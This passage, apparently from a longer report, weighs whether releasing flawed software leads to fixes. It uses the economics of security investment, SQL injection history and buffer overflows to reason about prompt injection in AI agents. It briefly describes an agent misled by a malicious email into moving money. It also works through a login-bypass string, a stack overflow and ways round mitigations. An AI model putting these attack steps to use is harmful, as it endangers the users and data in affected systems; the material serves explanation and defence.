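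The time needed to stop every attack depends heavily on how many attacks each repair stops. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and testers come across one at random each round. By Majumdar and Chavan's formula, repairing them one by one takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks belong to ten families of 100, and each repair stops a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds. Releasing the software to millions of users can increase the number of rounds in a month, but repairs that stop whole families help far more.

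The list of possible attacks may not be finite, either. AI systems accept ever longer inputs and gain new tools, which makes new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that developers may then eventually block each attack while, at any given moment, some other attack still works. Retraining can also weaken earlier protections, so the condition that repairs are never undone is hard to meet. When developers learn of an attack from an incident, they can only prevent later incidents.

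Majumdar and Chavan's economic model separates finding flaws before attackers do from repairing the damage quickly afterwards. In one numerical example, attackers cost little to deploy and break in 58% of the time, whether the defender invests in both abilities or only in finding flaws. But investing in both cuts the average time that attackers have access from 0.58 units to 0.25. The inputs were chosen for illustration, so the numbers matter less than the mechanism. Fast repair is valuable when an attacker could otherwise read someone's messages for weeks, but much less so when an agent transfers money within seconds of reading a malicious email.

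### Hospitals that spent before and after breaches

Models can show that waiting might be worthwhile, but finding out whether organisations that wait do better takes data. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, compared spending before attacks with spending after them in American healthcare. In Owen Graduate School of Management's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data*, Johnson describes the argument they set out to test, which is close to Böhme and Moore's: threats keep changing, so a hospital should watch for attacks before deciding where to spend. Johnson thinks this overlooks how much an organisation learns by looking for its own weaknesses.

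The study followed 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009. It counted security spending as proactive if it came before a breach and reactive if it came in response to one. Kwon and Johnson used a hazard model, which relates each organisation's characteristics to how soon it suffers a failure. In a version based on the estimated prices of the security products, each additional unit of proactive investment was associated with a failure rate about 4% lower, a statistically significant difference. The difference for reactive investment was 0.2%, which was not significant. Proactive investment was also associated with smaller breaches and lower costs for notifying patients, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*.

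This counts against waiting, but it doesn't refute the models. Hospitals that spend early may be better run in other ways, and those that spend after a breach may have been weaker to begin with. Kwon and Johnson corrected for some of this self-selection, but nobody assigned the policies at random. The products they studied, such as firewalls and antivirus software, were also so well known that a hospital didn't need to suffer a breach to learn that it should have them. In that respect, the hospitals were like the music store that faced little uncertainty.

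Where regulations pushed organisations to invest, the 4% reduction from proactive investment shrank to about 1%. One explanation is that organisations under a mandate aim to satisfy the rule and don't analyse their own threats. But in the same model, mandates were associated with a much lower failure rate. For an organisation with no recorded security investment, the rate with mandates was roughly a fifth of the rate without them. So the finding that voluntary spending works better is not evidence that the rules failed.

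*Where is IT in Information Security*, a study of 260 US-listed companies over eight years, found that investing in security measures may not prevent breaches unless the company also becomes more aware of the threats and the available countermeasures.

### Selling first and fixing later

Software vendors have a reason to wait that hospitals lack, because one repair can serve every customer. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, model a vendor that can release a product early with more bugs and patch it afterwards. Writing a patch has a fixed cost, but sending out another copy costs almost nothing. A $1 million patch costs $100 per customer if there are 10,000 customers and $1 if there are a million. The model therefore implies that a vendor should release a buggier product early and patch it once the market is larger.

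This is probably the best economic support for the incentive premise. Arora and colleagues find that a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, since customers would gain from having it sooner. When two firms compete, the one whose product customers value more releases earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but it also invests more in patching.

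All of this assumes that the vendor can write a patch. If nobody knows how, a larger market only exposes more customers to the flaw.

Publicity might make vendors repair flaws sooner, as Schneier argued from experience. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested this statistically with records from the US National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003 and found that public disclosure speeds up patches. The Shape of Code's *response time* (2016) plotted the same data as a survival curve, which shows how long flaws remain unpatched, and found that the curve does not support this popular belief. The two results could both be right, because researchers may report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors would hurry to patch those anyway. A simple comparison would then make disclosure look less effective than it is.

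There is clearer evidence that legal pressure speeds up repair. In *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues combined the national database with vendors' own records and found that vendors patch faster when they face legislative pressure. Both studies concern flaws that vendors could patch, so they don't show that pressure leads anyone to find a repair for an unsolved class of flaw.

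### When every defender waits

Böhme and Moore's music store is the only target in their model. Real attackers choose among thousands of targets and use money from one to fund attacks on others. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) simulates these conditions with 5,000 companies, 50 ransomware groups and 200 insurers. Its ransom sizes, recovery costs and typical security budgets come from industry data. In each round, every company invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever has the lowest expected cost.

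Most companies do nothing most of the time, so average protection falls almost to zero and the ransomware groups grow rich from the early victims. By the time companies start to invest seriously, the attackers have too much money to be stopped. The companies end with nothing in all 100 runs.

Hastings and Sethumadhavan then required every company to spend a minimum share of its resources on security each round. A 1% minimum, about what real companies spend, still led to total loss. The companies resisted more attacks, but the attacking groups survived on small, weak targets, and the other companies eventually spent their wealth on defence. With a 2% minimum, the average company could stop more than 70% of attacks within about ten rounds. The groups couldn't afford to continue, and attacks fell to zero. The companies kept a sizeable part of their wealth and spent less on security overall than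 under the 1% rule. Minimums of 3% to 5% also stopped the attacks but wasted money.

The simulation is too pessimistic to be a forecast, as Hastings and Sethumadhavan accept. Companies in it earn nothing, so their wealth can only shrink. When the researchers let wealth grow by 1% or more per round, companies prospered despite the ransoms, with almost no security. The 2% figure therefore shouldn't be taken as a recommended budget. A minimum level of security spending also works in the simulation only because spending reliably stops attacks, and it is uncertain whether it would do so for prompt injection.

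Waiting can be rational because of a coordination problem. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, distinguish protection, which can benefit everyone on a network, from self-insurance such as backups, which benefits only its owner. In one of their models, everyone's safety depends on the average level of protection. Suppose ten firms each expect to lose $10,000 to attacks, and full protection costs each firm $2,000. If all ten pay, each gains $8,000 overall. But a firm that pays alone raises the average by only a tenth, which reduces its expected losses by $1,000. That is less than the $2,000 it spent, so it is rational for each firm to wait for the others to pay.

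### Good for the defender, costly for others

Waiting makes sense for a defender who is unsure where attacks will come, can detect and survive them, and can quickly buy a defence that costs less than the harm it prevents. Some agents with an unsolved flaw could meet these conditions. For example, a company might let a customer service agent issue refunds of up to $50. The company logs every refund, each loss is small, and if attackers find a trick, somebody can lower the limit the same afternoon. Lowering the limit costs little and reduces the losses, though it leaves the flaw unsolved. Waiting is much riskier with an agent that has free use of the company's bank account, because the first successful attack could bankrupt the company.

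Even when waiting is right for the company, it can be wrong for everybody else. Böhme and Moore say that their model leaves out the public costs of insecurity, and that public policy may have to make up for the underinvestment it describes. Like the vendor of the bookkeeping agent, the music store could rationally refuse a defence that prevents more harm than it costs. If the $16,500 package stopped attacks 60% of the time, it would save the store only $15,000 a round, but if each attack also cost customers $10,000, the package would prevent $21,000 of harm in total.

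Hospitals are in much the same position. By 2013, American healthcare organisations had reported more than 650 breaches affecting nearly 22 million patients, according to the Owen Graduate School of Management. Johnson argues that patients suffer the real harm, through lost privacy and a lasting fear of fraud, while regulators fined only a few of the organisations. The insurer WellPoint paid $1.7 million for a breach involving more than 600,000 people, less than $3 a person.

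## SQL injection, whose fix was older than the attacks

The economic case for waiting assumes that defenders who see attacks can then adopt a defence that works. This was true of SQL injection from the start, because a complete defence existed before anyone published an attack. The history of SQL injection therefore shows how quickly attacks lead people to use a defence that is already available.

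### A login form, built two ways

Most websites keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a site checks logins by joining pieces of text into a command:

```
"SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND password = '" + password + "'"
```

If a visitor enters the name `alice` and the password `rosebud`, the database receives:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'rosebud'
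```

It finds an account only if both match. (A real site should store passwords in scrambled form, but that doesn't affect the flaw.) An attacker who doesn't know Alice's password can enter `alice' -- ` as the name and `x` as the password. The database then receives:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' -- ' AND password = 'x'
```

The attacker's quotation mark ends the name early. Two hyphens begin a comment in SQL, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password check, and the site logs the attacker in as Alice.

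A *parameterised query* has placeholders where the visitor's text would go:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

The site sends the name and password separately, as parameters. The database works out the structure of the command from the text with the question marks and only then fills in the values, so nothing in a value can change the structure. The database searches for a user whose name is literally `alice' -- `, finds nobody, and the login fails.

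This is a fix and not just a mitigation, because it works whatever the attacker types, so programmers don't have to predict what an attack will look like. Narisetty and colleagues sum up the history of such flaws as "detection lost and structure won". But a placeholder can stand only for a value, not for the name of a column, so a site that lets visitors choose how to sort a list still has to check their choice. The fix also protects only the queries that use it, so a site with one unprotected query is still open to attack.

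The main alternative is *escaping*, which puts a character, usually a backslash, before each quotation mark in the visitor's text so that the database treats the quotation mark as an ordinary character. CISA and the FBI consider this kind of cleaning brittle, hard to enforce across a large program and often easy to bypass.

### The fix came first

The idea behind parameters is almost as old as SQL. *System R* (Astrahan, Blasgen and colleagues, 1976) described an experimental IBM database whose query language, SEQUEL, later became SQL. An operation called BIND let a program connect one of its variables to a query. For example, a query for the programmers in a particular department referred to a variable Z, and the database took the department number from Z. The number never became part of the query's text. IBM's researchers wanted to make the database convenient for ordinary programs to use,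 not to stop attackers.

Commercial software had the same feature by the early 1990s. ODBC, a standard way for programs to use different databases, appeared in 1992. According to the manual page *SQLPrepare (ODBC 1.0, Core)*, a program could put question marks in a command, have the database prepare it once and then run it repeatedly. Microsoft's *SQLBindParameter Function* notes that version 1.0 already had a function for supplying the values. In August 1995, the developers of DBI, the database library for the Perl programming language, added a new way to attach values to placeholders, partly to make programs run faster. Engineers had good reasons to build parameters apart from security.

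*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), published in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on Christmas Day 1998, was the first public description of the attack. It showed that a visitor to a website could add extra commands to the ones the site sent to Microsoft's SQL Server. The author's real name is Jeff Forristal, according to eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013). A colleague had reported the flaw to Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem. The same article also recommended the fix. It suggested escaping quotation marks and checking that numbers were numbers, but "best of all" was to keep the commands in the database as stored procedures and pass them the visitor's input as parameters.

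Attacks on real sites followed. In February 2000, rain forest puppy described in *How I hacked PacketStorm* how he broke into a security website through its discussion software. In *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, a paper for the 2001 Black Hat security conference, Litchfield called the flaw "all too common" and blamed developers for understanding it poorly or not knowing about it at all. By 2008, attackers had automated the process. The Pwnie Awards, a set of humorous security prizes, cited reports that attackers had compromised more than half a million websites that year.

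### Why programmers didn't use it

Many early websites ran on the free programming language PHP and the free database MySQL. MySQL did not offer prepared statements, its version of parameterised queries, until 2004, and PHP's original MySQL functions never supported them.

PHP instead had a feature called magic quotes. The manual page *What are Magic Quotes* explains that it was on by default and put a backslash before every quotation mark in a visitor's input. It began as a convenience for passing form data to a database, and people came to rely on it as protection.

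This default wasn't very secure. Numbers in SQL don't need quotation marks, so a site might look up an order with `WHERE id = 5`. If a visitor entered `5 OR 1=1` instead of `5`, the input contained no quotation marks to escape, and the database returned every order. The *Phrack* article had described the same gap in a Microsoft product that escaped quotation marks automatically. Magic quotes also added backslashes to text that was never going to a database, so an email might greet a customer as O\\'Brien. Programmers responded by stripping out the backslashes or turning the feature off.

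Six days after the PacketStorm advisory, a PHP user complained about these backslashes and asked for placeholders like those in Perl. The request, PHP's *Magicquotes is not good* (2000), included an example of input that could have fetched the administrator's password from an unprotected query. A week later, a PHP developer replied that anyone who disliked magic quotes could call an escaping function by hand. The PHP project then closed the request. MySQL lacked placeholders, but PHP could still have added them, because a library can insert the values safely before it sends the command.

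PHP gained newer MySQL functions with proper parameters in 2004, but the old ones remained. A PHP developer's post, *On rumors of PHP dropping MySQL*, recalls that people kept choosing the old functions even for new projects, and that they were too widely used to remove. In late 2012, PHP's developers voted on whether programs that used them should produce a warning. PHP's *ext/mysql deprecation* records the objections:

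- Thousands of tutorials taught the old functions.
- WordPress, the popular publishing system, could not run without them.
- Some hosting companies might not offer the newer ones.
- Good developers had used the old functions safely for years.

The developers approved the warning by 25 votes to 12, and it appeared in June 2013. They removed the functions in PHP 7.0, which came out in 2015. When a developer named Nikita opened the discussion about what to remove, another participant complained that the tutorial site w3schools was still teaching the functions.

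WordPress had made its own copy of magic quotes, a poor mitigation that many plugins had come to rely on. In 2011, somebody suggested removing it after giving plugin authors fair warning. Nacin (2011), in *add_magic_quotes() Plans for removal?*, rejected the idea on behalf of WordPress, because attackers might then exploit millions of sites and WordPress would have caused it.

Web frameworks, which are ready-made foundations for building sites, offered a better solution by applying the fix automatically. In Django, released in 2005, a programmer can write `User.objects.get(name=name)`, and the framework generates the SQL and passes the name as a parameter. This is less work than joining strings, so programmers use the fix even if they have never heard of SQL injection.

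### What the delay cost

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for American shops and restaurants. Attackers got into its network through SQL injection and stole card data during 2008. In August 2009, US prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez and two unnamed accomplices with stealing more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and several other companies.

TalkTalk, a British telecoms company, lost the personal details of 156,959 customers to the same kind of attack in October 2015. The attackers used old web pages that TalkTalk had acquired with another company's British business. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined TalkTalk £400,000, or about £2.55 per affected customer. It also found that TalkTalk had not noticed a successful attack on the same pages that July or another attack in September.

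The largest of these cases by number of organisations came in 2023, almost 25 years after the *Phrack* article, when a criminal group called Cl0p exploited SQL injection in MOVEit, a file-transfer product. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites an estimate by the security company Emsisoft that the attacks affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people. Most of those people had probably never heard of MOVEit and had no say in whether anyone used it. MOVEit's maker, Progress, released patches for three critical vulnerabilities in about two weeks. Each patch closed only particular holes, but a review before release of how the product built its queries could have prevented all flaws of this kind.

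CISA and the FBI published their SQL injection alert in March 2024 in direct response to MOVEit, according to Dark Reading's *CISA Seeks to Curtail 'Unforgivable' SQL Injection Defects* (2024). They asked software executives to order formal reviews of their code and asked customers to check whether their suppliers had done so. In *Secure by Design Alert* (2024), an editor at the security training organisation SANS called SQL injection the "least necessary" vulnerability and took its survival in expensive business software as a sign that "Ship Fast" will always beat "Secure by Design".

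### Is SQL injection now rare?

In a more hopeful post, David C of the NCSC writes that attacks peaked around 2010, that a decade of breaches led to better defaults, and that SQL injection is now rarely seen in websites. The post gives no figures to support this account, and the public records seem at first to contradict it.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), the latest edition of the list, ranks SQL injection second, up from third in 2024. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that MITRE attributed almost 1,000 more new CVE entries to it than in the previous year. MITRE warns that entries increased for most kinds of weakness, and that changes in who classifies them also affected the numbers. The running totals are uncertain too, since in mid-2026 Exploit Intel's *CWE-89* counted 19,544 SQL injection vulnerabilities and GCVE's *CWE-89* counted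 28,895.

In OWASP's Top 10 for web applications, by contrast, injection fell two places to fifth in the 2025 edition, according to The Engineering Codex's *Application Security Engineering*. But *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026) reports that injection still has more CVE entries than any other category on the list, over 62,000. The category also includes cross-site scripting and other attacks, so we can infer little about SQL injection itself from either the fall in rank or the CVE total.

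David C could still be right about websites. CVE entries mostly describe software distributed for others to install, and leave out code that a company writes for its own site. An obscure plugin for displaying full-screen images gets an entry just as MOVEit does. So the number of entries can rise because there is more software, or more people examining it, while the share of websites with the flaw falls. Attackers also seem to exploit the SQL injection vulnerabilities in these entries less often than some other kinds. MITRE's 2025 data include only four known to have been used in attacks, compared with 20 for a related flaw that lets attackers run operating system commands.

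So the flaw is probably much less common in a typical new website than it was in 2010, but it is far from gone in software generally. Even if it is rare, a single instance can expose the data of thousands of organisations when one product holds it all.

The claim that breaches led to better defaults is harder to check. PHP's developers mentioned security when they argued for abandoning the old MySQL functions, but they also complained that the code was hard to maintain and lacked useful features, and they didn't cite any particular breach in the proposal. Frameworks spread at least partly because they saved programmers time. Breaches very likely made developers more willing to switch, but it is hard to know how much sooner they switched because of them.

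### Adoption without invention

Because the fix came first, SQL injection was arguably never a known and unsolved flaw. It came closest on sites that used PHP and MySQL between 1998 and 2004, when neither product had parameterised queries built in. Even then, a careful programmer could escape text and check numbers, and Perl programmers had placeholders. The case is therefore not evidence that releasing a flawed product leads anyone to discover a missing fix. That matters for prompt injection because David C doubts it will ever have an equivalent of the parameterised query.

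The learning premise gets some support, because public release let an outsider discover an important flaw. Forristal found it by studying products that were already on sale, after their makers had missed it, and Microsoft dismissed his report. But the later breaches added little to what programmers needed to know, since Forristal had already told them in his 1998 article to use parameters.

The incentive premise fits this case much less well. Cardholders, TalkTalk's customers and the people whose files passed through MOVEit suffered much of the harm, while the people best placed to change the defaults, such as PHP's developers, suffered almost none. Uptake of the fix was slow partly for this reason and partly because so much code and teaching material relied on the old way. PHP removed its unsafe functions about 17 years after the *Phrack* article, and the change only reached sites that upgraded.

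PHP could have added placeholders when a user asked for them in February 2000, eight years before the thefts from Heartland. Defenders of release could say that PHP and MySQL did enormous good by making websites cheap to build, and that stricter tools might have put beginners off. That may justify releasing PHP and MySQL, but not leaving out placeholders, which are no harder to use than escaping by hand.

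## Memory-unsafe languages and the long reliance on mitigation

Programmers could prevent SQL injection by writing their queries a little differently, but they had to use a different language to rule out buffer overflows. Much of the world's software was already in C and C++ by the time attacks became common, so developers spent heavily on mitigations for decades. Much of that spending followed a series of worms, programs that copy themselves across a network. This history supports the incentive premise better than the other three do.

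### Sixteen bytes and a return address

The standard explanation of the attack comes from Aleph One, in *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit*, a 1996 article in *Phrack*, the magazine that later published the first account of SQL injection. This C function has the same flaw as one of the article's examples:

```
void greet(char *input) {
    char name[16];
    strcpy(name, input);
}
```

The second line sets aside a buffer of 16 bytes, which is room for 15 letters and the zero that marks the end of a piece of text. The third line copies a visitor's input into the buffer. The copying function, `strcpy`, continues until it reaches a zero and never checks whether the text fits. An attacker can use this to take over the program:

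1. When the program calls `greet`, it stores a return address, the place in the code to go back to afterwards. The return address and the buffer are close together in a region of memory called the stack.
2. The attacker sends text that is too long, and the excess overwrites the return address.
3. The attacker has put machine instructions in the text and chosen the excess bytes so that the new return address points to those instructions.
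4. When `greet` finishes, the processor goes to the new address and runs the attacker's instructions with all the program's permissions.

Aleph One first tests the flaw with a long string of capital As. A computer stores each A as the hexadecimal number 41, so the return address becomes 41414141. The program crashes because it has no memory at that address. To turn the crash into a break-in, the attacker has to supply working instructions and find the right address.

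A memory-safe language tracks the length of each buffer and checks that every read or write stays inside it. In Java, for example, a program that tries to write a seventeenth item into a sixteen-item array gets an error. A memory-safe language also prevents a program from using memory it has already freed, which may now hold something else. C leaves both jobs to the programmer.

Even careful programmers can write code with buffer overflows. Cowan, Wagle and colleagues surveyed the attacks and defences in *Buffer Overflows* and called the flaw the "vulnerability of the decade". According to a 2015 summary of the survey, also titled *Buffer Overflows*, code that uses C's safer copying functions can still overflow if the programmer miscounts by one. The printing program lprm still had an overflow after an audit for them.

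Safer languages were available throughout this history. Some FORTRAN systems checked array boundaries in the early 1970s, Lisp is older than C, and Java appeared in 1995. But the checks slow programs down, and many safe languages also rely on a garbage collector, a background process that finds and frees unused memory. This made these languages a poor choice for operating systems, and new programs still had to work with existing C code. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, does most of its checking before the program runs and needs no garbage collector, so it can be about as fast as C.

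### Known in 1972, exploited in 1988

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described an operating system that copied information without properly checking the addresses, so a user could insert code and "seize control of the machine" (quoted in Shostack + Friends, *Buffer Overflows and History*, 2008).

The 1972 study also described the remedy and the main obstacle to it. A secure system should keep code separate from data, and check that nothing it reads or writes overflows the boundary of an array. But Anderson's panel thought replacing all the existing computer systems would not be feasible, and called it futile to patch known faults without a better technical foundation.

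On 2 November 1988, the Morris worm spread through the early internet, partly by overflowing a buffer in a program that gave out information about a computer's users. Spafford explains in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that the program read its input with `gets`, a standard C function that doesn't check its length. At the time, the programmer Paul Vixie called this bug "a big surprise" in a message that Appcanary's *A tale of two worms, three vulnerabilities, and one National Security Agency* reproduces.

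The worm is usually estimated to have infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. That estimate was weak, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. It reportedly came from applying one university's infection rate to the whole network. A Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate and put the losses between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm did no permanent damage, but experts told GAO that a few changes would have let it erase files.

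Researchers at Berkeley posted patches for the worm's two software flaws within about a day. More than a month later, several vendors reportedly still had not supplied any. One vendor told GAO that a single repair could require a dozen different patches, and that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. Customers were also slow to install patches. Soon after the worm, intruders entered a computer at MITRE through a different flaw, which MITRE had patched on many of its machines but not on that one.

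The worm led to the creation of computer emergency response teams, but programmers kept using C in the same way. Spafford complained in 2003 that many experienced programmers still used functions like `gets`, that the C standard still included them, and that there had been hundreds of buffer overflow vulnerabilities since the worm. The standard dropped `gets` in 2011.

The first big attack therefore produced very little pressure to remove the cause. One likely reason is that most victims were universities and government laboratories, which lost staff time but could not take much business elsewhere.

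Aleph One's article may have had more effect. Shostack + Friends credit its open discussion of the technique with getting defences built into compilers and operating systems. The timing fits, since Cowan's group published StackGuard, an early compiler defence, in 1998. But Aleph One wrote that discoveries and attacks had increased sharply in the months before the article, so the attacks could have prompted those defences.

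### How worms changed Microsoft

In 2001, the Code Red worm used a buffer overflow to infect more than 359,000 computers running IIS, Microsoft's web server software, according to WeLiveSecurity's *What are buffer overflow attacks how are they thwarted* (2021). It defaced web pages and tried to overwhelm a White House web server. Nimda followed that September and spread through email, shared folders and other routes.

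There is unusually direct evidence that these worms changed Microsoft's spending. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalls that Code Red and Nimda made some customers reconsider using IIS. The worms also led Microsoft's C++ compiler team to consider adding defences automatically, and the company's researchers began work on tools to find security bugs.

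Bill Gates sent every Microsoft employee a memo on 15 January 2002 that made "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed it in full. Gates mentioned the previous year's "highly publicized computer viruses" along with the September 11 attacks. He told staff to choose security when it conflicted with new features, and warned that otherwise people would be unwilling or unable to use the company's other work. The memo is a commercial example of the incentive premise, because Gates feared losing customers.

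Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, described the sequence later that year in Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. After Code Red and Nimda, the company first gave customers tools for securing their systems, then asked how to get ahead of the problem. Lipner said that this "to a large part" led to the decision behind Gates's memo. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* gives much the same explanation and adds the "I Love You" virus of 2000.

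These accounts all come from Microsoft, which might prefer to say it responded well to a crisis. Lipner's group had already been trying to remove vulnerabilities since early 2000, and Gates was also worried about the prospects of .NET, a new software platform. But Lipner was speaking within about a year of the worms, and he described how the work grew from a specialist group advising individual teams to all the Windows developers stopping their other work after the memo.

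Four people trained about 8,500 Windows staff in the last week of January 2002. From 1 February, those staff worked only on security. They listed possible attacks, reviewed code and turned off features that most customers didn't need, and each file in Windows needed sign-off from an individual developer. Gates told customers that the work took nearly twice the 30 days Microsoft had expected. InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* reported that it cost more than $100 million, which is about $12,000 per engineer. Datamation's *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003* gives $200 million, ten weeks and 11,000 engineers, possibly because it counts work on other products.

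The money bought improvements. Microsoft's *Advancing Security* reports that Windows Server 2003, the first server system built under the new process, had nine critical or important security bulletins in its first 300 days, down from 40. Across all products, Microsoft issued 72 bulletins in 2002, compared with 60 in 2001 and 100 in 2000, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). Such counts depend partly on what a company chooses to publish.

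The review also missed an important buffer overflow. Microsoft released a patch for it on 16 July 2003, and Redmond Channel Partner's *Blaster Worm Exploits RPC DCOM Vulnerability* (2003) lists Windows Server 2003 among the affected versions. At least three groups published code to exploit the flaw within a week of the patch. The Blaster worm appeared on 11 August, 26 days after the patch, and infected unpatched computers.

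Windows XP came out in 2001 with a firewall, which can block unwanted network connections, but Microsoft left it off by default. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003) reports that within days of Blaster, Lipner announced that new copies of XP would have it on. He thought leaving it off had probably been the right decision in 2001.

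Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update, turned the firewall on for existing users in August 2004. Todd Wanke, who managed the project, told Thurrott's *Programming Windows* that the original plan was only to enable the firewall and ship the update. Wanke remembers Blaster and the earlier Slammer worm as the background, but dates the first discussions to June or July 2003, before Blaster. Blaster may therefore have enlarged a project that Slammer had already prompted. The work was planned for three months but took more than a year, and the result was big enough that Microsoft could have sold it as a new version of Windows, according to Thurrott.

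Microsoft also became much faster at responding. eWeek's *Sasser* reports that recovery took 38 days after Blaster but only five after Sasser, a worm that spread in the spring of 2004. Practice is a better explanation for the difference than the new firewall default, which came with Service Pack 2, after Sasser. Microsoft's *Sasser worm anniversary MSRC learnings* (2005) says that Slammer had prompted the company to write an incident response plan, which it was only beginning to use when Blaster arrived. The default firewall and automatic updates may better explain why there was no major network worm the next year.

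### Four mitigations and how attackers responded

Most of the technical work went into making overflows harder to exploit. The first widely used defence was the *stack canary*, a secret number that the compiler places between a buffer and the return address. An overflow that runs up to the return address changes the canary first. The program checks the canary before the function returns and stops if it is wrong. Microsoft used its version, the /GS option, to build Windows Server 2003. Lipner said the slowdown was "inconsequential", but acknowledged that the option doesn't keep anyone from writing a buffer overrun. Attackers responded by overwriting important data that the canary didn't protect, or by using a second bug to read the secret number.

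With *non-executable memory*, the processor refuses to run instructions from areas meant for data, so code in the attacker's text cannot run. Many older computers worked this way, but later designers gave it up for better performance, according to the 2015 summary of Cowan and colleagues' survey. Service Pack 2 added it to Windows XP on processors that supported it. Attackers then stopped sending their own instructions and used ones already in the program. In return-oriented programming, an attacker fills the stack with return addresses. Each leads to a fragment of legitimate code that performs one small step and then returns to the next address.

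That technique requires the attacker to know where the fragments are, so operating systems began to load programs at unpredictable places in memory, a defence called *address randomisation*. If a library could be in any of 256 places, a worm that guessed one and tried it on 1,000 computers would take over about four of them and probably crash the others. More possible places make guessing harder, but attackers can often avoid guessing, because the parts of a library normally move together and a bug that reveals one address can reveal the rest.

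*Memory tagging*, the newest of these defences, gives the same small label to a block of memory and to the pointers that may use it. The processor stops the program if a pointer's label differs from the memory's. Arm's version has 16 labels, so an attacker's random guess still matches about one time in 16, although each wrong guess can alert the defender. Researchers have also found ways to learn the labels from side effects of how processors run code.

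These mitigations spread because programmers could often add them to old code by changing a setting and recompiling. They also made attacks harder. The security researcher James Forshaw says in Microsoft's anniversary article that exploitable bugs in Windows are definitely harder to find than they were 20 years earlier, but that there are more places to look. Skilled attackers still find them, and the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* reports that memory errors make up the overwhelming majority of the zero-days (flaws exploited before a patch exists) that Google's researchers have recorded in real attacks.

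### Writing only the new code safely

After nearly two decades of mitigations, memory errors were still the most common kind of serious flaw in some of the most widely used software. Microsoft reported in 2019 that they accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year, and in 2020 Google's Chrome team found a similar share among the browser's serious security bugs.

Google's Android operating system had a similar problem. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell from more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% for the first time in 2025. A share can fall because other flaws become more common, but the number of memory safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, by Google's count.

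Google achieved this without rewriting most of Android's existing C and C++. Its developers wrote more and more new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, and in 2025 they added slightly more Rust than C++ to the parts that Google develops itself. This works because flaws are most common in recently written code, while developers and outside researchers have already found many of the flaws in older code.

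Suppose a program contains 1,000 memory flaws. Each year, developers find and fix a quarter of the remaining flaws, and new C code adds 250, so the total stays at 1,000. If all new code is memory-safe instead, the total falls to 750 after one year and about 237 after five, even if nobody rewrites the old code. If only half of the new code is safe, about 620 flaws remain after five years, and the total never falls below 500.

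The flaws that survive for years may be the hardest to notice, but the example assumes that all old flaws are equally easy to find. An attacker needs only one surviving flaw. AI tools that search old code with little effort could make the total number of flaws fall faster, but attackers can use these tools too.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory safety vulnerabilities per million lines. At that rate, Android's five million lines of Rust would contain about 5,000. Google had found one and fixed it before release. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because the C and C++ figure is historical and researchers have had less time to examine the Rust code. But even if there were 50 undiscovered flaws for every one found, Rust's rate would be about 1% of the rate for C and C++.

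That one flaw was a buffer overflow in code marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers suspend some of its checks. About 4% of Android's Rust is marked this way. The flaw would not have been exploitable, because Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks with guard pages that turn an overflow into a crash. Mitigations are therefore still useful after developers adopt a fix.

Rust also seems to save Google's developers time. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers have to undo medium and large ones only about a quarter as often. Google's developers didn't choose languages at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they do in each. But if Rust causes most of it, companies have a reason to adopt the fix even when insecurity costs them nothing.

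Governments have encouraged the switch to memory-safe languages without requiring it. In December 2023, CISA and its partners asked software makers to publish roadmaps for the switch, and a White House report made a similar case in February 2024. CISA and the FBI later advised makers of existing products to have a roadmap by the start of 2026, but companies that ignored the advice faced no fine. Google had already been adding Rust to Android for several years when that guidance came out.

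### What the money bought, and what it didn't

The worms of 2001 to 2004 clearly increased spending on security, whereas the Morris worm of 1988 had little effect on how companies wrote software. One difference was that Microsoft controlled the software the later worms attacked. Everyone knew it was Microsoft's, and customers were considering leaving. Users of the flawed Unix programs depended on many vendors, none of which had as much to lose. The incentive premise seems to hold only when visible harm threatens the income of a company that can make the repair.

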